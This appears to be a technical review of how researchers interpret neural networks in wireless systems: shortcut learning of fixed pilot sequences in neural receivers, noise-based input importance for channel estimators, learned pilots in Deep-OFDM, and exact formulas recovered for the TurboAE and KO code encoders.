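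In the data cells, the distortion changes from grid to grid. It acts roughly like extra noise, together with a common gain α of about 0.85. The pilots pass through the same amplifier, but a sequence that never changes is always distorted in the same way. The pilot on subcarrier k therefore arrives with its own fixed gain b_k. The least-squares channel estimate becomes b_k·h, whereas the data experience α·h. Dividing by this estimate multiplies every data symbol on the subcarrier by

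α/b_k

This factor was about 14% off on a typical subcarrier. In 16-QAM, the real part of a symbol can be −3, −1, 1 or 3 on a suitable scale, and the receiver places a decision boundary at 2. If b_k is 14% larger than α, a 3 shrinks to 2.63, so it takes less noise to push it across the boundary.

A network can cancel this error by storing one ratio, b_k/α, for each subcarrier. Its BER then falls as if it had learned to correct the amplifier. With another pilot sequence, the stored ratios are wrong and add a new error. Machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a regularity that happens to hold in its training data.

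### A network that stores the pattern

Tasin and Al-Imran simulated multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) links, which have several antennas at each end. With two at each end, each receive antenna picks up a mixture of both transmitted signals, which the receiver has to separate. The channel in each cell is then a 2 × 2 matrix H instead of a single number h. Each transmit antenna sends its pilots while the other is silent, so that the receiver can measure the four entries of H.

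The grids had 64 subcarriers and 14 time slots, with 16-QAM data and pilots of +1 or −1. The amplifier's average input power was 3 dB below saturation, and the simulation also included oscillator phase noise. The results below give the change in BER relative to a conventional LMMSE receiver. They are for two antennas at each end and, unless stated otherwise, an SNR of 30 dB, the highest tested.

The positive control was a small network placed after the conventional equaliser, with a separate learned matrix for every subcarrier so that it could store the ratios. It reduced the BER by 21.9% with the sequence it was trained on. It raised the BER by 2.6%, 2.7% and 9.7% with three other fixed sequences, and by 15% with random sequences. The average gap between the training sequence and the other fixed sequences was about 27 percentage points, and training ten times longer widened it to 37.

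Several experiments support the claim that the separate matrices store the pattern. When all subcarriers shared one matrix, the gap was only 1.5 points. When blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 subcarriers shared a matrix, the gain on the training sequence fell from 22% to 12.2%, 6.0%, 3.7% and 2.1%. This is expected if each block can store only the average of a pattern that varies almost randomly between subcarriers. The advantage of separate matrices disappeared in a simulation where the pilots bypassed the amplifier.

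In a test close to a substitution test, the researchers also replaced the network with a formula that corrects the channel estimate by the exact ratios for the training sequence. On that sequence, the formula reduced the BER by 21.1%, compared with 22.1% for the network. On two other sequences, it raised the BER by 12.9% and 23.6%, compared with 2.6% and 9.9% for the network. The formula therefore closely matches the network's gain on the training sequence but overestimates its harm on the others. Tasin and Al-Imran conclude that the network stores most of the pattern, but not all.

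### The neural receiver from the Sionna tutorial

A network with separate weights for every subcarrier is an easy case for such a test, so the researchers also adapted the neural receiver from the Sionna tutorial, a convolutional network similar to DeepRx. It has four residual blocks with 128 feature maps each and about 3 million parameters. The original has no input for the pilots, so they added the least-squares channel estimate and the equalised symbols as inputs to let it work with any pilot sequence.

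The table shows how much this receiver reduced the BER. Negative values mean that the BER rose.

| Pilots in training | Training steps | Training sequence | Other fixed sequences | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sequence | 4,000 | 28.7% | −7.9% | −19.1% |
| One fixed sequence | 12,000 | 38.6% | 20.0% | 10.9% |
| One fixed sequence | 36,000 | 48.1% | 39.1% | 30.1% |
| New sequence in every batch | 4,000 | 28.2% | 29.0% | 24.4% |
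| New sequence in every batch | 36,000 | 47.8% | 48.7% | 44.9% |

In the last two rows, "training sequence" means the same sequence as in the first three. After 4,000 steps, both ways of training gave a gain of about 28% on this sequence, so a test on it alone could not distinguish them. But the receiver trained with one sequence was worse than the conventional receiver on all other sequences.

Longer training reduced the gap from 37 points to 9. The 9-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only three training runs (95% interval −0.5 to 18.5), but the gap was positive in every run at each of the three SNRs tested.

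The amplifier does not explain the whole gap. When the researchers repeated the longest training with a perfectly linear amplifier, a gap of 6.4 points remained, again with a wide interval. They suggest that phase noise may be responsible, but did not test this. Phase noise makes neighbouring subcarriers leak into each other, and the effect on the channel estimate depends on the ratios between neighbouring pilots, which are constant for a fixed sequence.

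### Four remedies

Changing the pilots during training removed the gap in both networks. The neural receiver kept its gain, but the network with separate matrices kept only about 1%, so almost all of its apparent success had come from the fixed pilot sequence.

Smoothing the channel estimate requires no training. It fits a straight line through the estimates on nine neighbouring subcarriers. Because the pilot error jumps from one subcarrier to the next while the channel changes slowly, the fit reduces the error from about 14% to 5% and barely alters the channel. Smoothing lowered the BER on all 107 sequences tested, by 30% on average. However, it relies on echoes being short. On one channel model, it raised the BER by 27% at a delay spread of 300 nanoseconds and almost sixfold at 1,000 nanoseconds.

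A receiver that has an accurate model of the amplifier can instead divide by the pilots as they leave the amplifier. This reduced the BER by 23.5% on average over the 107 sequences and worked equally well at every delay spread. But assuming the wrong type of amplifier doubled the BER.

The last remedy is to choose pilots with constant amplitude over time, such as Zadoff–Chu sequences. The amplifier then affects every sample equally and leaves no pattern across subcarriers. With Zadoff–Chu pilots, the gap for the network with separate matrices fell to 0.1 points. In 5G, though, reference signals often occupy only some of the subcarriers, and their amplitude then varies over time.

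Smoothing is also a useful baseline. Even after the longest training with changing pilots, the neural receiver outperformed smoothing only at 30 dB, where its BER was 26% lower. The two were level at 24 dB, and the neural receiver's BER was 33% higher at 18 dB.

The problem is probably most serious for published results from simulations. A 5G link varies its pilots with the time slot and the cell, so a gain tied to one pilot sequence would disappear on such a link. Sionna, by contrast, generates the same pilots every time by default. Tasin and Al-Imran did not check which published studies kept that default. Their amplifier setting is also rather extreme, with slightly more distortion than 5G permits for 16-QAM. With 1 dB less input power, the distortion met that limit, but the neural receiver still had a gap of 25 points after short training.

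### How much noise can each subcarrier tolerate?

XAI-CHEST searches for the inputs that matter to a channel-estimation network, so researchers don't need to suspect beforehand that the network depends on the pilots, as they do when testing other pilot sequences. Gizzini and colleagues proposed it in *Towards Explainable AI for Channel Estimation in Wireless Communications* (2023) and developed it further in *Explainable AI for Enhancing Efficiency of DL-based Channel Estimation*. The method adds as much noise to each input as it can without harming the channel estimate, and treats subcarriers that can carry a lot of noise as unimportant.

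They applied the method to a small network for Wi-Fi links between vehicles. These links use 52 active subcarriers, four of which carry pilots. A classical algorithm first estimates the channel on every subcarrier. On the data subcarriers, it treats its own decisions about the transmitted symbols as pilots, so wrong decisions cause errors in the estimates. The network then refines these estimates with three hidden layers of 15 neurons each.

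Once this network is trained, its weights stay fixed, and a second network learns a noise level b_j between 0 and 1 for each input j. Its loss is

L = E − λ · mean(log b_j)

where E is the squared error of the channel estimate with the noise added, and λ sets how strongly the loss rewards noise. The logarithm means that doubling a noise level earns the same reward at any level, whether from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.5 to 1.

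The four pilots received the lowest noise levels, about 0.1, in nearly all of the tests. This is unsurprising, since the estimates at the pilots do not depend on symbol decisions. To choose a cut-off, Gizzini and colleagues retrained the estimator on the subcarriers below each of several noise levels and kept the set with the lowest BER. On a channel with long echoes, the best sets had 28 subcarriers for QPSK, 20 for 16-QAM and 11 for 64-QAM. On a channel with shorter echoes, the four pilots were enough for all three constellations and gave a lower BER than all 52 subcarriers. On both channels, using only the 48 data subcarriers was worse than using all 52.

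Dropping inputs also reduces computation. With only the four pilots as input, one estimate took 4,640 operations instead of 7,520, or 38% fewer. A network with a single layer of 15 neurons needed 3,620 operations and kept the best BER. With 10 neurons it needed 2,480, a third of the original number, and matched the original network with all its inputs, but with 5 neurons it failed.

The larger savings come partly from removing layers, which might also have been possible with all 52 inputs, but Gizzini and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also do not compare their chosen sets with simple alternatives of the same size, such as the four pilots plus evenly spaced data subcarriers. The sets they classed as irrelevant performed poorly, but those sets lack the pilots, so this is only weak evidence of how well the method ranks the other subcarriers.

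### When two subcarriers carry the same information

Neighbouring subcarriers often have almost the same channel, which makes the noise levels hard to interpret. To see why, suppose a linear estimator multiplies input j by a weight w_j, and the noise is independent for each input. Noise of level b_j on input j then adds w_j²b_j² to the squared error, and the loss is smallest when b_j is inversely proportional to |w_j|.

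Suppose an input with a weight of 1 receives a noise level of 0.2. If the estimator averages two identical inputs, each has a weight of ½ and receives a level of 0.4. With five, each has a weight of 0.2 and receives the maximum level of 1, so all five would count as unimportant, although the estimator needs at least one of them. Another estimator might put its whole weight on one of the five and ignore the rest. Its output would be the same, but one input would count as important and four as unimportant. The noise levels therefore describe how a particular network distributes its weights but can't show which inputs carry unique information.

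The closest Gizzini and colleagues came to testing identical inputs was their channel with shorter echoes, where most data subcarriers received the maximum noise level. They attribute this to redundancy, since the channel varies smoothly and a few subcarriers suffice. For 64-QAM on the channel with long echoes, they say instead that wrong symbol decisions made the estimates on many subcarriers too poor to be useful. A high noise level can therefore mean that an input is redundant or that it is unreliable.

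To tell these apart, a researcher could retrain the estimator without one subcarrier, without its neighbour, and without both. If performance drops only when both are removed, the two are redundant. But the original estimator may still use inputs that a retrained one does not need, as with the smaller networks that Ngorima and colleagues trained.

### A transmitter that seems to have invented a pilot

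*Deep-OFDM* (Ankireddy, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) raises the question of what a receiver depends on when it gets no pilots. A convolutional network at the transmitter, called the modulator, was trained jointly with a neural receiver. The modulator takes a grid of constellation symbols and spreads each one over neighbouring cells. Without pilots, the system had about the same block error rate as a neural receiver with a learned constellation and two time slots of pilots, and it delivered 14% more data because it could use those slots for data.

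Ordinary QAM looks the same after a quarter turn, so the receiver needs some phase reference. One known solution is a superimposed pilot, which shares its cells with the data. In each cell the transmitter sends

√(1 − A) · X + √A · P

where X is the data symbol, P is a known pilot and A is the share of power given to the pilot. The receiver can recover the pilot by averaging, because the data average to zero. If A is 0.1, the pilot has an amplitude of 0.32. Averaged over 100 cells with the same channel, the data leave a residue of about 0.09, so the channel estimate is off by roughly 30%. A good receiver can then improve it by detecting the data and subtracting them.

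Ankireddy and colleagues looked for such a pilot in the modulator's output. They averaged the transmitted grid over many messages, giving a matrix of 128 subcarriers by 14 time slots. If the modulator sent only zero-mean data, this average would be close to zero. They then applied a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one profile over frequency and one over time. The first pattern was much stronger than the rest, so the average was approximately rank one, and its phase was constant across the grid. They interpret it as a superimposed pilot that the modulator learned on its own.

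The low rank is weaker evidence than it seems. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and the data symbols have the same statistics in every cell. Apart from effects at the grid's edges, the average output must therefore be the same in every cell, and a nonzero constant matrix has rank one. Ordinary superimposed pilots also needn't have low rank; a random pattern of +1 and −1, for example, does not. The important finding is that the average isn't zero. The share of transmitted power it contains would be more informative than its rank.

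Any random signal can be split into its average and a zero-mean remainder. The researchers also split the output this way and point out that the result has the same form as a superimposed pilot plus data, but the average works as a pilot only if the receiver uses it.

### Was the learned pilot ever removed?

Ankireddy and colleagues added a conventional superimposed pilot to the modulator's output without removing or replacing the learned pilot. The combination performed better than either method alone. This shows that adding a second pilot helps, but it doesn't show that the receiver was using the learned one.

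One of their simpler modulators consists of an ordinary QAM mapper, a single linear convolution and a normalisation step that can add a constant. It worked to some extent without pilots. QAM symbols average to zero, so only the constant can give the output a nonzero average. Without it, reversing the sign of every data symbol would reverse the sign of the whole transmitted grid. The receiver could not distinguish this from a channel of the opposite sign, so it could not determine the bits that select the quadrant. By this argument, the constant is the only part of this modulator that can act as a pilot, and setting it to zero would be a clean test of how much the receiver depends on it. The argument does not apply to the full modulator, whose nonlinear layers can give the receiver other ways to determine the sign.

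A later version of the paper, *DeepOFDM* (Hebbar, Ankireddy and colleagues, 2025), no longer mentions the learned pilot. It attributes the system's success to the shape of the transmitted constellation, which is not symmetric under a quarter turn, so the receiver can read the phase from the data. This version uses a smaller modulator and different training conditions, so the two networks may work differently.

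The two explanations are compatible. If a constellation looks the same after a quarter turn, its average m must equal im, so m is zero. A constellation with a nonzero average therefore lacks this symmetry. A constellation can also lack it when its average is zero, as with three points spaced 120 degrees apart.

Hebbar and colleagues tested their explanation by filling every data cell with the same constellation symbol and using one time slot of pilots. Nearly every block failed, while a neural receiver for ordinary QAM got only moderately worse. When they used eight different symbols at random, the system worked again. They conclude that the gains come mainly from the asymmetry. But a grid of identical symbols is very unlike the training data, and the experiment has no condition that keeps the variety of symbols while restoring the symmetry.

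Another of their experiments suggests that asymmetry does not explain the whole gain. For each input symbol, they replaced the modulator's varying outputs with their average, which gives a fixed constellation. This constellation keeps the overall average and the typical asymmetry, but it performed only modestly better than an ordinary learned constellation and clearly worse than the full modulator. Part of the gain therefore depends on how the modulator adapts each output to the neighbouring symbols.

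A variant of the pilot-rotation test could separate the two explanations by rotating only the average part of the transmitted grid by 90 degrees and leaving the remainder unchanged. If the receiver takes its phase from the learned pilot, its decisions should move by one quadrant. If it takes the phase from the shape of the remainder, they should not change. A mixed result would suggest that it uses both.

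### The same symptom from different networks

Changing an input can expose a shortcut even if nobody understands how the network works. If a receiver's gain vanishes with a new pilot sequence, the receiver must have depended on the old one. But different computations can produce the same dependence. In the fixed-pilot study, the network with separate matrices and the Sionna receiver both reached a gap of 37 points. Longer training had widened the gap for the network with separate matrices and narrowed it for the Sionna receiver, which suggests that they learned the pattern in different ways.

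Tasin and Al-Imran name two ways the convolutional Sionna receiver could tell subcarriers apart, which it must do to correct each one differently. Its normalisation layers have a separate scale and offset for every cell, and these make up 1.8 million of its 3 million parameters. It could also infer position from the edges of the grid. Tasin and Al-Imran propose training a version that uses the same normalisation parameters in every cell. If the gap vanished, this would show that a network needs the separate parameters to learn the shortcut. If the gap remained, the new network might have learned to rely on the edges instead.

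A more direct test would be to replace each scale and offset in the trained receiver with its average over all subcarriers, then measure the BER again with the training sequence and with others. If only the extra gain on the training sequence disappeared, the receiver would be storing the pattern in these parameters. If the BER rose equally on all sequences, the parameters would serve some more general purpose, and researchers would have to look for the pattern in the feature maps instead.

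## TurboAE and KO codes: recovering the formula of a learned code

An encoder is easier to explain than a receiver because its input is a string of bits without noise. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago found exact formulas for the encoder of TurboAE, an error-correcting code learned by neural networks. They later reduced the encoder of another learned code, KO, from 13,446 parameters to eight numbers. The same approach has not worked for the two codes' decoders, which take noisy input.

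### How a turbo code protects a message

The simplest error-correcting code sends every bit three times, and the receiver takes a majority vote. If noise flips each transmitted bit with probability 10%, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens 2.8% of the time. Better codes use the same redundancy but make each transmitted bit depend on several message bits. Often the transmitted bit is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Parity is written with the symbol ⊕, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1.

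A convolutional code slides a short window along the message and, at each position, sends the parity of certain bits in the window. The windows overlap, so each message bit affects several transmitted bits. The BCJR algorithm (named after its four inventors) computes the exact probability that each message bit is a 1, given the noisy signal.

A turbo code produces three streams, so 100 message bits become 300 transmitted bits. In the classical design, the first stream is the message itself, the second comes from a convolutional code, and the third comes from a convolutional code applied to a shuffled copy of the message. Because of the shuffling, or interleaving, an error pattern that is hard for one code to repair is usually easy for the other. Exact decoding is impractical for long messages, so the receiver runs BCJR on the two codes in turn, using the LLRs for the message bits from each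 run as a starting point for the next.

TurboAE, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps this layout but replaces each of the three encoders and each BCJR step with a small convolutional network. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder networks together, with simulated Gaussian noise between them. For messages of a few hundred bits and SNRs below about 1 dB, TurboAE is about as reliable as a modern turbo code. The original encoder outputs real numbers, but the exact formulas are for a variant, TurboAE-binary, whose encoder ends in a sign function and sends only +1 or −1.

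### Five message bits per transmitted bit

In *Interpreting Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) first asked which message bits each transmitted bit depends on. The architecture allows at most nine, from four places back to four places ahead, because each encoder network, or block, has two convolutional layers, and each layer combines a position with the two neighbours on each side.

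To find out which of the nine message bits matter, they measured each bit's influence, which is the share of messages for which flipping that bit changes the output. Influence is 1 for every bit in a parity and 0 for a bit that never affects the output. In all three blocks, only the five middle bits had an influence above zero. The convolutional filters are also five positions wide, which the researchers believe is a coincidence.

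They estimated the influences from random messages, which could miss a bit that matters only in rare cases. Nine bits have only 512 combinations, so a computer can easily rule this out by trying them all.

The first two and last two transmitted bits of each block follow different rules because the network pads its hidden layer, as well as its input, with zeros. In block 1, for example, the first transmitted bit is the inverse of the first message bit. Mulgund, Shekhar and colleagues replaced these edge rules with the ordinary ones and found a negligible change in BER (*Evaluating interpretations of deep-learned error-correcting codes*, 2022).

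### Three formulas

Five bits have 32 combinations, so Devroye and colleagues could write out each block's complete truth table and convert it into a formula. In the table below, u₃ is the message bit at the same position as the output, u₁ and u₂ are the bits two places and one place ahead, and u₄ and u₅ are the bits one place and two places back. A bar means "not", and two bits side by side mean "and". Block 3 receives the shuffled message.

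| Block | Formula for the transmitted bit | Inputs, out of 32, on which the nearest parity is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅ ⊕ ū₂u₃ū₄(1 ⊕ u₁u₅) | 3 |
| 2 | u₁ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅ | 0 |
| 3 | u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ ū₃ū₅ | 8 |

Block 2 is an ordinary convolutional code. Blocks 1 and 3 each add a nonlinear term to a parity. For example, if the five bits are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, the first three terms of block 3 give 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0. Since u₃ and u₅ are both 0, the last term is 1, so the output is 0 ⊕ 1 = 1.

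The influences alone nearly determine these formulas. In block 3, the influences of u₁ through u₅ are 1, 1, ½, 1 and ½. An influence of 1 means that flipping the bit always flips the output, so the function must be u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ XORed with a function of only u₃ and u₅. Flipping either of those two bits changes the output for half of the inputs, and the only two-bit functions that behave this way are AND and its variants with inverted inputs or output.

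Block 1 has influences of 15/16, 13/16, 13/16, 13/16 and 15/16. Subtracting each from 1 gives the influences of the term the block adds to a full parity, which are 1/16, 3/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. For each message bit, 16 pairs of inputs differ only in that bit, so the added term changes value across 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 pairs in total. A term that is 1 on a single input changes across five pairs, and one that is 1 on two inputs changes across at most ten. A theorem about cubes in several dimensions shows that with four to 16 inputs the term changes across at least 12. The term must therefore be 1 on three inputs, two of which each differ from the third in one bit. Devroye and colleagues point out that influences do not normally identify a function this precisely.

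They also looked for each block's nearest parity without using the truth tables or assuming a fixed window. They used an optimisation program to find the convolutional code whose output differed least from the block's on random messages. For blocks 1, 2 and 3, the best codes differed on about 10%, 1.5% and 24.3% of the transmitted bits, including those at the edges. According to the truth tables, the figures away from the edges should be 9.4%, 0% and 25%, so block 2's entire 1.5% must come from its edge bits.

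### Block 3 as a sum of parities

The Fourier expansion of a Boolean function shows how closely it resembles every possible parity. To compute it, write each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, so that ⊕ becomes multiplication. Any function of five bits is then a unique weighted sum of the 32 parities of those bits. The weight of a parity, called its Fourier coefficient, is

coefficient = 1 − 2d

where d is the share of inputs on which the function and the parity differ. A coefficient of 1 means that they always agree, −1 that they always disagree, and 0 that they agree half the time. For a function with outputs of ±1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. They are often described as energy.

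The expansion of block 3 is short enough to do by hand. Let A and B be the ±1 versions of u₃ and u₅. The term ū₃ū₅ is 1 only if both bits are 0, so in ±1 form it must be −1 when A = B = 1 and +1 otherwise. This expression does that:

½(1 − A − B − AB)

At A = B = 1 the expression is ½(1 − 3) = −1. If only A is −1, it is ½(1 + 1 − 1 + 1) = 1, and the other two cases also give 1. Multiplying by the ±1 versions of u₁, u₂ and u₄ gives the whole block. Its four nonzero coefficients each have size ½, and their squares add up to 1, so no terms are missing.

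Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, estimated these coefficients by running the encoder on random messages.

| Parity | Coefficient from the formula | Estimate from the network |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ | +0.5 | 0.4982 |
| u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ | −0.5 | −0.5004 |
| u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅ | −0.5 | −0.5014 |
| u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₃ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅ | −0.5 | −0.4995 |

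Block 3 has four equally good parity approximations because its four coefficients are equal in size. Each approximation is right on 24 of the 32 inputs, once the three parities with negative coefficients are inverted. In the preprint of the 2022 paper by Devroye and colleagues, the formula for block 3 begins with an extra "1 ⊕" that the published version omits. This term would reverse all four signs, so the measured signs support the published version.

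Block 1 passes the same check. Its extra term is 1 when u₂ = 0, u₃ = 1 and u₄ = 0, unless u₁ and u₅ are both 1. This is true for three of the 32 inputs, so the largest coefficient should have magnitude 1 − 2 × 3/32 = 0.8125. The estimate was −0.81, and the leading "1 ⊕" implies the negative sign.

### Searching 2¹⁰⁰ parities

A researcher who did not know the window would have to consider all 2¹⁰⁰ parities of the 100 message bits. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, from cryptography, finds those with large coefficients by elimination. It divides all parities into those that include the first message bit and those that do not, and estimates the total energy in each group. It discards any group with an estimate below γ²/2, where γ is the smallest coefficient worth finding. Then it splits the remaining groups by the second message bit, and so on. After 100 splits, each remaining group contains one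 parity.

The search stays manageable because the groups' energies add up to 1, so only a few groups can have high energy. With γ = 0.45, the value used for block 3, at most 19 groups can survive any split if the estimates are accurate to within γ²/4.

The algorithm estimates a group's energy from many random pairs of messages. The two messages in each pair have the same values for the bits the algorithm has not yet split on, and independent random values for the rest. The algorithm multiplies the encoder's outputs for the two messages, adjusts the sign of the product according to the parity under test, and averages the results over all pairs.

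The smallest number of encoder runs per estimate that gave the right answer was 25 for block 2, 200 for block 1 and 800 for block 3. If each estimate in a full search uses new messages, block 2 takes about 5,000 runs in total, because one group survives each of the 100 splits and produces two new groups to test. Block 3 takes roughly 600,000, because four groups survive most of the splits. These totals exclude the trial runs that Devroye and colleagues needed to choose γ, for which they have no systematic method.

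The search is unnecessary for TurboAE because 32 runs give the whole truth table once the window is known. It would be more useful for a larger encoder, such as one with a 40-bit window, whose truth table would have about a trillion rows, but only if a few parities held most of the energy.

### From single bits to parities

Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues retrained TurboAE-binary from scratch several times and tracked the same coefficients through training. At the start, parities of a single bit nearly always had the largest coefficients, so each stream mostly repeated one message bit. Later, parities of several bits had the largest coefficients. In the four runs shown for block 1, at most five of the 32 coefficients accounted for 95% of the energy at the end of training.

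By this measure, the network that Jiang and colleagues released is less concentrated. The formula for its block 1 has one coefficient of size 0.8125, seven of size 0.1875 and 24 of size 0.0625. The largest coefficient holds 66% of the energy, but reaching 95% requires 20 coefficients.

Parities may be natural stopping points for training. To test this, the researchers built a small turbo code for 10-bit messages, used the Fourier coefficients as its parameters and decoded it with BCJR. They then changed the coefficients gradually from one set of three parities to another. Both ends of each path were local minima of the loss. A code made of three copies of u₁u₂ ⊕ u₃u₄, which is as far as possible from every parity of its four bits, was not a local minimum. But each path covers only one direction among many, and the researchers note that TurboAE's networks may be unable to produce some functions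 of five bits.

### Do the nonlinear terms help?

Replacing the learned encoder with the exact formulas would be uninformative, because their outputs differ only at the edges. Mulgund and colleagues used the parity approximations instead, and fine-tuned TurboAE's decoder for each one. They also tested each approximation with a BCJR decoder.

With either decoder, one of the tied parities for block 3, 1 ⊕ u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄ ⊕ u₅, gave a lower BER than the learned encoder, while another, u₁ ⊕ u₂ ⊕ u₄, gave a higher BER. Both agree with block 3 on exactly 75% of inputs, so agreement with the network does not predict how well a code works.

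The shorter parity may do worse partly because flipping one message bit changes fewer transmitted bits. A flip changes five bits in stream 1, four in stream 2 and as many in stream 3 as the parity has terms. The total is 12 for the worse parity and 13 for the better one, so the worse parity gives the decoder slightly less evidence against a single wrong bit. This can't be the whole explanation, because the parity of all five bits would give 14 and it did not perform best.

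Because the decoder was fine-tuned, the experiment suggests that a code can perform well without the nonlinear terms, but it does not test whether the parities describe the learned encoder. For the original decoder, using the parity versions of blocks 1 and 3 would be equivalent to inverting about 11% of the learned code's transmitted bits.

Mulgund and colleagues conclude that training did not find the best possible code. As further evidence, they say that the truth table of block 3 is unbalanced, with 15 ones and 17 zeros. But block 3 must have 16 of each, because flipping u₁ always flips its output. The count does fit the formula for block 1, so the argument still holds for that block.

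Mulgund and colleagues also used the formulas to test a limit of the architecture. Classical turbo codes are usually recursive, meaning that they feed earlier results back into the window, so changing one message bit can alter the stream far beyond that window. A convolutional network with a fixed window can't do this. They converted their formulas into recursive codes and decoded them with BCJR. The exact version improved dramatically, and above 1.5 dB it beat two standard turbo codes. However, those two codes have shorter memories, and one of five randomly chosen recursive codes with the same memory as TurboAE beat the exact version. Without recursion, the TurboAE formulas beat all five random codes, so training had apparently found a good nonrecursive code, the only kind the network could represent.

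### A decoder that is not BCJR

The learned decoder has the same overall structure as the classical one, with six rounds of two steps each, so each step might approximate BCJR. Devroye and colleagues compared the whole decoder with BCJR by pairing BCJR with the exact formulas. The learned decoder had a higher BER than BCJR below 0.5 dB and a lower one above it. BCJR is exact for a single convolutional code, but alternating between two codes is not, which leaves room for a network to do better.

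The decoders also respond differently to unfamiliar noise. Mulgund and colleagues replaced Gaussian noise with t-distributed noise, which has more extreme values. Without retraining, the learned decoder clearly beat BCJR, which was still using a Gaussian noise model. When they gave BCJR the correct noise model, it clearly beat the learned decoder.

The LLR formula shows how much the assumption matters. For a transmitted +1 or −1 and Gaussian noise of variance 1, a received value of 6 gives an LLR of 2 × 6 = 12, which is near certainty. For the t-distribution in these tests (three degrees of freedom, scaled to variance σ²), the formula is

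LLR = 2 log[(σ² + (y + 1)²)/(σ² + (y − 1)²)]

With the same variance, a received value of 6 gives only 1.3, because such a value is probably an outlier and provides little information about the bit. The learned decoder might be robust because it limits the effect of extreme values in a similar way. One could test this by raising a single received value step by step and recording the output LLRs, but the published comparisons measure only BER.

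In 2023, Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues trained a decoder of the same design for another code, whose encoder was a directly trained lookup table. This time, replacing the decoder with BCJR left the BER almost unchanged. They suggest that the network may have learned something like BCJR. Similar error rates are weak evidence of that, but the result does show that what such a decoder learns may depend on the encoder and the training.

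### Cross-entropy and bit errors

TurboAE's training minimises cross-entropy, but users care about BER. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues worked out how far the two can diverge. Let B be the BER of one message bit with the best possible decoder, and C the cross-entropy of that bit, measured with base-2 logarithms. Then

2B ≤ C ≤ −B log₂ B − (1 − B) log₂(1 − B)

A BER of 1% is compatible with any cross-entropy from 0.02 to 0.081. It is 0.02 if noise erases 2% of the bits and leaves the rest certain, so the decoder guesses the erased bits and gets half right. The cross-entropy is 0.081 if every bit is equally doubtful.

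Training can therefore result in a code with more bit errors than necessary. The researchers constructed an artificial example with one message bit and four possible transmitted symbols, in which the encoders with the lowest cross-entropy have a BER of 40.275% and the best achievable is 40%. The conflict arises only when training also changes the encoder. For a fixed encoder, the decoder that outputs the true probabilities minimises both cross-entropy and BER, so this conflict does not affect receivers such as DeepRx that process a standard signal.

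Cross-entropy is also the sum of two parts. One is the uncertainty about the message that remains even with a perfect decoder, which depends only on the encoder. The other measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. *Decomposing the Training of Deep Learned Turbo codes*, by Mulgund, Devroye and colleagues, separates the two by computing the true probabilities exactly, which is feasible for turbo codes with up to 40 message bits. This shows how much a learned decoder could still improve, but not how it works.

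### KO codes: from 13,446 parameters to eight

KO codes are based on Reed-Muller codes, which build long codewords from short ones. Given two words u and v made of +1s and −1s, a Reed-Muller encoder outputs u followed by their position-by-position product, u·v. Each repetition of this step doubles the length. *Interpreting KO Codes* (Shekhar, Devroye and colleagues, 2025) studies KO(8,2), which turns 37 message bits into 256 transmitted numbers.

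At six stages, numbered 3 to 8, the KO encoder adds a learned correction, so that the second half of the word becomes

u·v + g(u, v)

A separate network with 2,241 parameters computes g at each stage, for a total of 13,446 parameters. The transmitted numbers are no longer limited to two values. The decoder adds networks to the stages of Dumer's algorithm, a fast recursive decoder for Reed-Muller codes. With these changes, KO(8,2) has a lower BER than the Reed-Muller code with Dumer's decoder.

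Shekhar and colleagues encoded random messages and recorded the inputs that reached each network. Since v is always +1 or −1, they could plot g as two curves, one for each value of v. The values of u could lie anywhere, but they clustered tightly around +1 and −1. The researchers therefore replaced each network with a table of four constants, one for each combination of signs. They left the decoder unchanged, and the BER was almost identical. This test is stricter than the one for TurboAE's parities because the decoder could not adapt.

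They also measured how much each stage contributes. Starting from the Reed-Muller code, they added the learned encoder and decoder networks one stage at a time, beginning with stage 8, which produces the final codeword. The BER improved noticeably with stage 8 and again with stage 7, when it matched that of the full KO code. Stages 3 to 6 made no significant difference. Their corrections were tiny compared with the ±1 values the encoder adds them to.

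Combining the two findings gives an encoder that uses plain Reed-Muller steps for stages 3 to 6 and a table of four constants for each of the last two stages. It has eight parameters and performs very similarly to the original when used with the same learned decoder.

Eight constants describe the encoder well, but it is still unclear why those values make a good code. One possible explanation is the distances between codewords, since noise is less likely to turn one codeword into another when they are far apart. In both the KO code and its simplified version, these distances are distributed much as in a code with random Gaussian codewords, which is very good but impractical to decode. With eight random constants, the distribution had a similar shape but a smaller average. However, training a smaller code, KO(4,2), to maximise the distances directly did not produce a better code than the corresponding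 Reed-Muller code, so a large average distance is not enough. The analysis also covers only one code size, and Shekhar and colleagues leave open whether it extends to KO(9,2).

### What remains unexplained in the decoders

A known encoder does not automatically yield a formula for the decoder. Shekhar and colleagues could not derive an explicit decoder for KO codes from their eight constants, because the encoder rescales each codeword by its own factor to fix its transmit power. Reed-Muller codes don't need this step, since every entry is +1 or −1 and all codewords therefore have the same power. The KO decoder would need the factor to invert the encoder's steps exactly, but the factor depends on the codeword it is trying to find.

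When they trained the learned decoder for the ordinary Reed-Muller code, it did not improve on Dumer's algorithm, which they argue is already optimal among decoders with that recursive structure. The gain must therefore depend on the changed encoder. It is also only a gain over a fast decoder, since a slower, near-optimal decoder gives the ordinary Reed-Muller code a lower BER than KO achieves.

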